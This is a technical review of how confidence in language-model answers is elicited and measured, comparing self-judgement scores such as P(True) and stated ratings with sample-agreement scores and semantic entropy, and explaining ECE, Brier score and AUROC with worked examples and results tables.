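# Discriminative and Generative Confidence in Language Models, and How to Combine Them

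## Confidence, calibration and the two ways of eliciting it

A large language model will answer almost any question, and its false answers usually read as fluently as its true ones. Confidence estimation gives each answer a number between 0 and 1 that should track the chance that the answer is correct. Researchers get this number from the model in two main ways. They can show the model an answer and ask it to judge whether the answer is correct, which gives a discriminative confidence, or they can sample more answers to the same question and measure how many support the original, which gives a generative confidence. The two numbers often disagree, and several research groups have tried to merge them into one better score. It is hard to establish whether a merged score contains more information or is merely lower than a score that was too high to begin with, and much depends on what the usual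 measures can detect.

A usable confidence score helps people decide what to do with a model's answer. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, suggest responding to a low-scoring answer by passing the question to a person or a different model, or by replying "I don't know". They also sample several answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score. For software, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, imagine a team that accepts high-confidence code after a light review, reads medium-confidence code closely and rejects the rest. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, add that a model could hedge its doubtful answers, and that a model with a search tool needs some measure of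 its uncertainty to decide when a search is worthwhile.

Without adjustment, the probability that a model assigns to its own words is not a reliable estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. Spiess and colleagues tested thousands of single-line code completions, and of those with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests. A high probability meant that the line was a likely continuation of the file, and many likely lines contain bugs.

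### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match accuracy, so that 70% of the claims scored 0.7 are true. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Calibration can only be checked over a group of claims, because a single claim is either true or false.

Three measures recur throughout the literature, and one example with ten claims can illustrate all of them. Suppose a model scores five claims at 0.9, and four of them are true. It scores the other five at 0.7, and two of those are true. In total, six of the ten claims are true.

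Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the claims into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

Here N is the number of claims and nₖ is the number in bin k. A lower ECE means better calibration. The bin at 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.8, so its gap is 0.1, and the bin at 0.7 has an accuracy of 0.4, so its gap is 0.3. Each bin holds half the claims, so ECE is 0.20.

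The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ in each claim and its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A true claim given a confidence of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and a false one has 0.81. At 0.7, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49. The squared errors for the ten claims add up to 2.5, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.25. A lower score is again better.

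AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) looks only at order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one, with a tie worth half:

AUROC = (pairs with the true claim higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all true–false pairs

Six true and four false claims make 24 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the false claim scores higher in 2. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

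Now replace every score s by 2s − 1. The 0.9s become 0.8 and the 0.7s become 0.4, exactly the accuracy of each group.

| Scores for the ten claims | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Rescaled: 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant: 0.6 for every claim | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Rescaling removed all the calibration error without changing AUROC. Any strictly increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the claims in the same order. Fitting such a function on labelled examples is called recalibration, and it adds no information about which claims are false. The bottom row shows that someone who knows only that 60% of the claims are true can reach an ECE of zero by giving every claim 0.6, with no ability to tell one claim from another. Both Spiess and colleagues and Yona and colleagues point out this weakness. Geng, Cai and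 colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that ECE also depends on where the bins fall.

The Brier score is harder to game because it depends on both calibration and ranking. The raw scores do slightly worse on it than a constant guess of 0.6, although they rank the claims much better. Spiess and colleagues turn this comparison into a skill score, the fraction by which a method reduces the constant guess's Brier score. It is −0.04 for the raw scores and 0.17 for the rescaled ones. They report that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

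If a model rates its own answers too highly, averaging those ratings with almost any lower number will reduce ECE, much as the rescaling did. A fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence that combining scores has added information. A rise in AUROC is considerably better evidence, because simply scaling the scores down cannot produce one.

AUROC also matters more for anyone who wants to filter out errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its low-confidence answers until the error rate falls to 5% also discards 52% of its correct answers. This loss is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. These percentages come from simulated data, so they will vary with the distribution of real scores. But most of the AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collected from earlier studies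 of factual question answering lie between 0.70 and 0.85, where the loss is large.

In practice, too, the methods that rank answers best are often not the best calibrated, as *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found when it compared more than ten methods on six families of reasoning models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to write out their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

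### One claim, two scores

Suppose a model is asked for a short biography of an invented astronomer and writes, "Ilse Brandt, born in Graz, joined the Leeds observatory in 1934." The sentence contains at least two atomic claims, each a self-contained statement of one fact. One is "Ilse Brandt was born in Graz."

One way to get a discriminative confidence is to show the model this claim and ask whether it is true or false. The score, written P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token. Suppose it is 0.9. Another way is to ask for a rating from 0 to 10, which gives a stated confidence, a number the model writes out as text (many papers call it verbalized confidence). Both are discriminative because the model assesses a claim it is given.

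To measure generative confidence, we give the model the original request another 20 times, sampling with enough randomness that the answers vary. Eight of the 20 new biographies support the claim that Brandt was born in Graz, and the other 12 give a different birthplace or none. The generative confidence is therefore 8/20, or 0.4.

We then need a way to decide whether each biography supports the claim. For one-word answers, an exact match may be enough, and the share of matching answers is called self-consistency. For longer texts, researchers often use an entailment model, also called an NLI (natural language inference) model, which takes two texts and returns the probabilities that one entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Chen and Mueller point out that even the best of these models were trained on limited data and can be unreliable on single-word answers, so they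 add an exact-match check. Another option is to ask a language model whether the sample supports the claim. This resembles a discriminative question, but it is about how two texts relate, not whether Brandt was really born in Graz.

The same model yields 0.9 and 0.4 for the same claim, yet the two scores can both be calibrated because they average over different groups of claims. Claims with a P(True) of 0.9 could be true 90% of the time, and claims with 40% support among the samples could be true 40% of the time. The Brandt claim belongs to both groups. The most principled reason to combine the scores is to estimate the accuracy of claims that have both a P(True) of 0.9 and a support of 0.4, which neither score provides alone.

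### Where the names come from, and their rivals

The names "discriminative" and "generative" for these two families come from *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024 and was published in revised form in the Findings of IJCNLP-AACL in December 2025. The word "discriminative" has a precedent in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which set out the expectation that, for many tasks, writing a good answer is harder than recognizing a wrong one, and called the difference the generator-to-discriminator gap. The size of the gap depends on the task. Computing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of a file, might show no gap, while recovering an input from its hash could show a large one, since a proposed input is easy to check but very hard to find.

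Chen and Mueller had already paired the two kinds of score in 2023 under other names. Their method, BSDetector, combines an "extrinsic" score for consistency among sampled answers with an "intrinsic" score from questions that ask the model about its own answer. "Intrinsic" has the opposite meaning in Spiess and colleagues' paper, which uses it for the token probabilities of the generated code (extrinsic in Chen and Mueller's terms) and calls self-judgement "reflective".

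The term "discriminative" is easy to misread because many papers use "discrimination" for what AUROC measures, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A discriminative confidence may be worse at this than a generative one.

The most common rival use of "generative" refers to likelihood. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) queries a model generatively by taking the probability of an answer given the question, P(answer | question), and discriminatively by taking P(correct | question, answer). The discriminative query is essentially P(True), but the generative score can be computed without counting samples. *RankAlign* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It measures how well the log-odds of an answer correlate, across candidate answers, with the log-odds of "Yes" when a prompt asks whether that answer is correct. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1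 − p)). The disagreement between what a model tends to produce and what it accepts when asked to judge is called the generator-validator gap.

The likelihood of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this sequence likelihood. It shrinks as the answer gets longer, however certain the facts are. Five tokens at 0.8 each give 0.33, and ten give 0.11. *LitCab* (2023) therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 in both cases.

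Sequence likelihood and generative confidence are related. If every answer had exactly one possible wording, the share of unmodified samples that repeat an answer would approach its sequence likelihood as the number of samples grew. But real answers have many wordings. "She was born in Graz" and "Graz was her birthplace" split the probability between them, while a count of supporting samples includes both. The count can therefore be high even when the likelihood of any single sentence is tiny. Counting also takes much more compute than likelihood, which needs no further samples.

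*GrACE* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2025; published at ACL in July 2026) adds a special confidence token to the model's vocabulary and fine-tunes the model to produce it at the end of each response. The confidence score is the probability of this token at that position, computed from the model's last hidden state, the vector it uses to predict the next token. To obtain training targets, the researchers fit a simple linear classifier on hidden states to predict correctness, then group the training answers by the classifier's output and assign each answer the accuracy of its group.

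GrACE's score is "generative" in the sense that the model produces it while generating, with no extra samples or follow-up question. Zhang, Liu and Patras classify verbalized confidence as generative for the same reason, although a self-rating is discriminative by the definition in *Atomic Calibration*. GrACE fits neither family well. It doesn't measure agreement among answers, so it isn't generative confidence as this report uses the term, and is closer to a trained form of self-assessment. It performs well against ordinary P(True) on some models. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.84 against 0.66 with Llama2-7B, but the two were practically level at about 0.82 with the small model Phi3-3.8B.

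### The Atomic Calibration study

Much of the evidence on the two families comes from experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They tested seven open models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and 8x7B, and Qwen2 7B, 57B and 72B. All are instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024, and none is one of the later reasoning models. The questions came from three datasets and called for biographies (Bios), long factual answers (LongFact), or descriptions of entities mentioned in real users' queries (WildHallu).

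A model answered each question in up to 512 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4o split the response into atomic claims and checked whether each was true. *LitCab* had studied claim-by-claim calibration a year earlier, splitting paragraphs into claims and scoring each by the probabilities of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead applied three discriminative methods and two generative ones. The discriminative methods elicit a true-or-false verdict on the claim alone, the same verdict with the topic supplied, or a rating from 0 to 10. The generative methods compare each claim with 20 further samples, and differ in whether they separate samples that refute a claim from samples that do not mention it. The extra sampling made generative scoring slower, at 1.3 hours per 500 samples on the group's hardware, compared with half an hour for discriminative scoring.

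The labels come from GPT-4o. When the researchers compared its work with their own on 30 samples, they found errors in 6.4% of cases, counting missing claims, claims split too finely and wrong verdicts. Even a score perfectly calibrated against the truth would therefore show some error against these labels, and a difference of a percentage point between two methods means little. The researchers also deliberately left out recalibration, in order to compare the raw scores that each method produces. This is a fair way to study elicitation, but it makes a method with inflated scores look bad on ECE even where simple rescaling would have corrected them.

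Calibration in this study has two levels. Claim-level calibration (which Zhang and colleagues call "atomic") compares the confidence in each claim with whether the claim is true. Response-level calibration ("macro") compares one confidence for the whole response with the share of its claims that are true. For a response with M claims, this confidence can be the average of the claim confidences, (c₁ + … + c_M)/M. Within each bin, ECE then compares the average confidence with the average share of true claims.

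In most cases, averaging claim scores gave better response-level confidence than baseline methods that score the response as a whole. This is plausible because random errors in the scores of many claims partly cancel when averaged, although systematic errors do not. For one of the models, averaging the simple support counts gave a response-level ECE of 0.054 on Bios, while averaging the 0-to-10 ratings gave 0.407. On LongFact the two methods were much closer, at 0.020 and 0.044. Splitting a response into claims therefore helps only to the extent that the claim scores are reasonable to start with.

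Zhang and colleagues also found that models which looked well calibrated at the response level did poorly at the claim level. For example, the ten claims from earlier could form a single response, with a confidence of 0.4 for the five claims of which four are true and 0.8 for the five of which two are true. The average confidence and the share of true claims are then both 0.6, so the response looks perfectly calibrated. At the claim level, however, the ECE is 0.40 and the AUROC is 0.29, which is worse than chance. Brier scores from the two levels are not comparable either, because a constant confidence of 0.6 on a response that is exactly 60% true gives a Brier score of 0.24 at the claim level and 0 at the response level.

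## Discriminative methods: the model judges its own answer

The true-or-false verdicts and 0-to-10 ratings in the Atomic Calibration study come from two older techniques, P(True) and stated confidence. Researchers take the model's judgement from its token probabilities in P(True) and from the text it writes in stated confidence. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so stated confidence is often the only technique available, but it can lose a good deal of information.

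### P(True), step by step

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, named P(True) and wrote the prompt that later studies adapted. They first sampled an answer from the model. A second prompt then repeated the question, gave the proposed answer, listed the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ended with "The proposed answer is:". They measured the probability the model assigned to each option as the next token, instead of having the model generate one.

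The two probabilities rarely add up to 1, because a model can also begin its reply in other ways. Dividing by their sum removes the remainder:

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

"Yes" and "No" stand for whatever labels the prompt uses. In the Brandt example, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "True", 0.08 to "False" and 0.20 to everything else, such as the start of an explanation. P(True) is then 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. Without the division it would be 0.72, which partly measures how likely the model is to follow the requested format. "True" and "true" are separate tokens, so it makes sense to add the probabilities of such variants first. If both labels together get only a few per cent, the result is based on replies that the model was unlikely to give.

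There is an equivalent formula in terms of logits, the raw numbers (z) that a model converts into token probabilities:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_Yes − z_No)/T))

At the temperature normally used, T = 1, a gap of 5 between the two logits gives a probability of 0.993 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997, so two rather different judgements both look nearly certain. At T = 2.5, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.96. Kadavath and colleagues found that this temperature largely fixed the calibration of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on human preferences that many chat models receive. For a two-way verdict, changing the temperature is a form of recalibration, so it does not change AUROC.

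Most of their experiments used models without that training, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest was well calibrated when it judged ready-made answers from multiple-choice tests, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. It had more difficulty judging its own answers. When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5, whereas later studies report inflated scores for chat models. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were still far more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall.

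A model has difficulty judging its own answers partly because its mistakes tend to seem plausible to it. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgments, though less for code and worked mathematics than for short answers. The score is still P(True), but the prompt now contains some of the evidence that a generative method would use.

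### Stated confidence and its formats

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares many ways of asking a chat model for its confidence. In the simplest, the model replies once with its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. In a two-turn version, the model gives its guess first and the probability after a follow-up message. In another version, the model gives several guesses, each with its own probability, and the researchers keep the guess with the highest one.

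They also let models choose a phrase from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted the phrases into numbers using either a survey of 123 people or the accuracy of answers given with each phrase on a separate set of questions. The second method needs labelled answers, so it is a recalibration.

In a multiple-choice verdict, the model writes one label from a fixed list, and the researcher uses the label itself, not its probability. If the only labels are "True" and "False", one verdict gives a score of 0 or 1. Tian and colleagues could not see the token probabilities of the commercial models they tested, so they asked for the verdict repeatedly and used the share of "True" replies as an estimate of P(True). With ten replies, the estimate is a multiple of 0.1. Even with sampling, this is discriminative confidence, because every sample is a verdict on the same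 answer.

| Format | What the model returns | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | Yes, unless estimated from repeated verdicts |
| Number with the answer | An answer and a number in one reply | No |
| Number in a second turn | An answer, then a number | No |
| Several guesses | A list of answers with a number for each | No |
| Multiple-choice verdict | One label, such as "True" or "Likely" | No |

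In these tests, stated confidence was better calibrated than the sampled version of P(True). With GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.068 when the model gave a numerical confidence with its answer, 0.131 when it gave one in a second turn, and 0.164 for P(True). Asking the model to reason step by step did not noticeably improve calibration.

On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut ECE from 0.234 to 0.065, mostly by lowering the confidence scores. When Tian and colleagues recalibrated both versions with a single fitted parameter, ECE was 0.084 with one guess and 0.051 with four. They also measured average accuracy as the model answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about, and this rose only from 0.744 with one guess to 0.763 with four. A model that has to list alternatives presumably assigns less probability to its top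 answer, and some later methods build on this by normalising a score over rival answers.

Tian and colleagues' best-known finding is that a chat model's stated confidence is often much better calibrated than its "conditional probabilities", with an ECE around half as large. But they estimated those probabilities from ten sampled answers, which is a form of self-consistency, so the finding does not show that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities.

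### Three ways to judge an atomic claim

Zhang and colleagues adapted these techniques to single claims from long responses. In DIS-SINGLE, the model receives one statement, with instructions to rely on its internal knowledge and reply only "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True". DIS-CONTEXT adds the topic, which helps when a claim could refer to more than one person or thing. Its prompt includes an instruction not to use the topic as evidence.

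DIS-RATING has the model give a number from 0 to 10 and needs no token probabilities. Its prompt includes the topic, as DIS-CONTEXT's does, so DIS-CONTEXT is the fairer comparison. The wording of the scale is ambiguous. A 10 means absolute confidence that the statement is true, while a 0 means no confidence at all about "whether the statement is true". A model that can't tell whether the statement is true could reasonably answer 0, but a calibration measure treats that 0 as certainty that the statement is false.

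Each cell below gives ECE first and AUROC second.

| Model | Method | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | DIS-SINGLE | 0.326 / 0.745 | 0.143 / 0.698 | 0.192 / 0.793 |
| | DIS-CONTEXT | 0.355 / 0.745 | 0.119 / 0.744 | 0.125 / 0.835 |
| | DIS-RATING | 0.268 / 0.711 | 0.035 / 0.669 | 0.053 / 0.798 |
| Mistral-7B | DIS-SINGLE | 0.302 / 0.752 | 0.204 / 0.666 | 0.240 / 0.751 |
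| | DIS-CONTEXT | 0.248 / 0.775 | 0.157 / 0.753 | 0.206 / 0.798 |
| | DIS-RATING | 0.445 / 0.650 | 0.100 / 0.679 | 0.197 / 0.681 |
| Qwen2-7B | DIS-SINGLE | 0.293 / 0.755 | 0.161 / 0.747 | 0.187 / 0.801 |
| | DIS-CONTEXT | 0.265 / 0.755 | 0.139 / 0.779 | 0.172 / 0.812 |
| | DIS-RATING | 0.415 / 0.642 | 0.035 / 0.626 | 0.082 / 0.704 |

Supplying the topic helped. DIS-CONTEXT had a higher AUROC than DIS-SINGLE in seven of the nine comparisons and the same AUROC in the other two. DIS-RATING usually did better than DIS-CONTEXT on ECE, which was lower in seven comparisons, but it was worse at telling true claims from false ones, with a lower AUROC in all nine.

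For Llama3-8B, the ECE of DIS-RATING fell from 0.268 on Bios to 0.035 on LongFact, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.711 to 0.669, so the model did not get better at judging claims. Most likely, its high ratings were better calibrated on LongFact because far more of the claims there were true. A constant, calibrated score has a Brier score of p(1 − p), where p is the share of true claims, and the Brier score of 0.120 on LongFact suggests that p was roughly 0.85. On Bios, an average of 47.5% of the claims in a Llama3-8B response were true.

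Qwen2-7B is an even clearer case. About half the claims in its biographies were true, and its ECE on them was 0.415. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average rating was around 0.9. A model that gives almost every claim a 9 will look well calibrated on a dataset where most claims are true and badly calibrated on one where half are false.

Zhang and colleagues' true-or-false scores ranked claims better than ratings did, whereas Tian and colleagues found stated numbers better than P(True). The experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but it probably matters that Zhang and colleagues had the exact token probabilities of small open models, while Tian and colleagues had to estimate P(True) from a handful of verdicts. Larger models in the Atomic Calibration study also gave better ratings than the small models shown here.

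### Overconfidence and saturation

A model is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) compared methods of eliciting confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the result as persistent miscalibration across those methods. Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct by recalibration with labelled data.

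Saturation is harder to repair. It occurs when most scores crowd into a few values, so that true and false claims are tied. Suppose a model uses only two scores, and gives the higher one to a share t of the true claims and a share f of the false ones. Counting ties as half, AUROC is

AUROC = ½ + (t − f)/2

If 99% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones get the higher of two scores, AUROC is only 0.545. Recalibration can make the two scores more accurate, but it cannot separate claims that have the same score.

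P(True) is less vulnerable to this because it is continuous. If many of the answers are wrong, scores of 0.993 and 0.9997 are both inflated, but they still rank the answers. A model that writes its confidence as a whole number may give both answers the same score, such as 99 or 100. However, *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that individual token probabilities can be highly saturated in mathematical reasoning, and that patterns across the whole solution are more reliable.

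Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, found that GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of their questions. Its stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.650 over 12 multiple-choice datasets, and trying 24 versions of the prompt made very little difference. For Llama 2 70B, they could also see the probability of the chosen option, which had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.548 for the stated confidence. That probability is a likelihood, not P(True), but the comparison shows that the model had usable information that was not reflected in its stated confidence.

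Saturation was still severe in a recent test of small models. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven models 524 TriviaQA questions and asked for an answer followed by a confidence percentage. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

Cacioli also tried a list of ten phrases in place of a number, but the prompt disrupted the task. Five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, so the experiment shows little about whether phrases work better than numbers. The percentage test used only one short prompt and one dataset, with no random sampling, and Cacioli notes that the same models might do better with a more elaborate prompt.

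In the companion study on self-consistency, Cacioli found an even more extreme case. Gemma 3 4B rated 97.7% of its trivia answers at 95 or higher, although only 57.2% of the answers were correct. The AUROC was 0.554. If all the high ratings had been tied, the AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.527, even if every answer rated below 95 had been wrong. Some of the signal must therefore come from small differences among the high ratings, such as 95 versus 100, which a system can easily lose by rounding the ratings or applying one threshold to them.

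### Confidence before and after solving

A model can also rate its chances of answering correctly before it proposes an answer. This is not strictly discriminative confidence, since the model assesses only the question, but comparing this rating with one made after answering shows how much the model gains from seeing its answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to rate its chances in advance. Its AUROC was 0.864 on trivia questions like those it had trained on and 0.606 on story completion.

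In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) made the comparison on two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using prompts alone. The first prompt asked the model for its chance of solving a problem and told it not to try. The model then worked through the problem with step-by-step reasoning. The last prompt showed it the problem and its answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The problems were 750 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

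| Model and task | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

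After solving, Sonnet's ratings on mathematics went from chance to fairly good. This is the only one of the six AUROC changes that is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the other five. On logic puzzles, Sonnet became significantly worse calibrated, while GPT-5.4 became better calibrated with almost no change in AUROC. A worked solution can give a model new evidence about its answer, but it can also raise the model's confidence in a wrong one. Kale found that confidence stayed high after hallucinated answers.

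Kale repeated the experiment in Marathi. Translating the questions barely changed the overall pattern, but both kinds of confidence were less reliable on 201 questions that native speakers had written about local events, based on Marathi news reports. So a score that works on a standard English benchmark may be much less reliable on subjects that the training data barely cover.

A stated confidence can also change when the same prompt runs again. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) measured this variation across repeated self-ratings of the same question. For a Claude model, the average standard deviation was 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but 0.127 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A single rating of 0.7 on GPQA is therefore hard to distinguish from one of 0.8. Self-ratings can still be somewhat informative on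 specialist material, since a Gemini model's ratings reached an area under the curve of 0.751 on medical exam questions.

### Where stated confidence forms inside the network

The model might make up the written number on the spot, only because it was asked for one. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. A language model keeps a vector, called a hidden state, for each token and updates it layer by layer, using information only from that token and earlier ones. The researchers' prompt had a line break after the answer, followed by a request for a confidence rating that ended in a colon. Any sign of confidence in the hidden state at the line break must therefore have formed before the model reached the request.

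The researchers added a vector associated with high or low confidence to the hidden state of one token at a time. The vector shifted the rating when they added it at the line break, mainly in layers 21 to 25, and at the final colon, mainly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token immediately after the line break. In another experiment, they copied the hidden state at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The second question's rating fell, although the question and its answer had not changed.

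Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses its answer automatically, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when it has to write a rating. The stored state also explained variation in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not. Information may also reach the rating by other routes, since the rating recovered only partly when the researchers corrupted the answer and restored only the state at the line break.

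The experiments identify what the rating depends on, but not whether it is accurate. Gemma 3 27B used most of the scale, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, much better than those of the small models in Cacioli's tests. Gemma 3 4B's written ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, but a simple classifier that Cacioli fitted to the model's hidden states at the end of the answer reached 0.805 on new questions. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, while the model gave its ratings without any, so the comparison is not like-for-like. It still shows that the hidden states contained far more information about correctness than the ratings conveyed.

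Some of that information seems to disappear when the model turns its internal state into a number. Cacioli cites Miao and Ungar, who found orthogonal directions in the hidden states for calibration and stated confidence, and Zhao and colleagues, who traced inflated ratings on wrong answers to specific circuits. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden state from which a model writes its confidence and translated it into token probabilities at each layer. By the last layer, high digits dominated for both correct and wrong answers. After training that rewarded honest confidence, the probabilities for wrong answers shifted towards low digits, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

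## Generative methods: agreement among repeated answers

Generative methods rely on a model's tendency to give the same answer when it has learned a fact well and different answers when it is guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given the same prompt each time, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The paper calls such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are arbitrary because they depend on the random seed.

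To score an answer, the method samples K more answers at a temperature above zero and takes the share that agree with it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as agreement.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

For short answers, a program can compare the strings. It usually converts both to lower case and removes articles and punctuation first, so that "The Danube." matches "danube". In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) compared ten samples per question this way for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on trivia questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Exact matching had an average AUROC of 0.791, compared with 0.793 for matching by meaning with an entailment model. They prompted the models to answer in as few words as possible, so matching by meaning improved little on exact matching.

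Self-consistency began as a way to improve answers to reasoning problems by sampling several solutions and keeping the most common final answer. The share of samples that give this answer can serve as a confidence score. SelfCheckGPT, another early method, compares the samples with one answer that the model gives at temperature zero. Suppose that answer is Graz, and of ten samples, five give Vienna, three give Graz and two give Linz. The most common answer, Vienna, has a share of 0.5, but the confidence in Graz should be 0.3.

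*Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (Rivera, Godbout and colleagues, 2024) tested exact-match versions of both methods on GPT-4, which rated the truth of political statements from 0 to 100. With ten samples, the share of the most common rating had an ECE of 0.226 and a Brier score of 0.303. The SelfCheckGPT version had an ECE of 0.179 and a Brier score of 0.354. Both Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Exact matching suits this task badly because it treats ratings of 80 and 85 as a disagreement, just like ratings of 80 and 10. Rivera and colleagues also stretched the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, which may have hurt calibration.

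Longer answers must be compared by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. Both directions are needed because "born in Graz" entails "born in Austria" but not the reverse. They attach the question to each answer before checking, since "Paris" alone isn't a statement. Their entailment model matched manual labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset.

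In some of the remaining cases, it is unclear whether two answers should count as the same. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998, but one of its samples gave only the year. Their check counted these as different answers, so the model looked uncertain.

One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a set of hallucination detectors from 2026, uses a cruder method that needs no entailment model. It counts the words across all the samples and treats words that are rare among them as a sign of hallucination. This method ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "Brandt taught Weiss" from "Weiss taught Brandt".

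### Semantic entropy

Instead of comparing the samples with one answer, Kuhn and colleagues sort them into groups with the same meaning and measure how widely the probability is spread across the groups. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

Entropy over meanings is zero when all the samples mean the same thing. In one published example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers form one group with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Entropy over the exact strings would be 0.94 in both cases.

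One way to estimate a group's probability is to add up the sequence likelihoods of its samples. For models that do not provide token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues also use a discrete version, in which P(c) is the share of samples in group c. The two versions performed similarly.

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, not about one particular answer. If 14 of 20 sampled answers are Vienna and six are Graz, the entropy is 0.61 whichever answer the user received, while the agreement scores are 0.7 for Vienna and 0.3 for Graz. Entropy is also not a probability, so measuring its calibration requires first mapping it onto a scale from 0 to 1.

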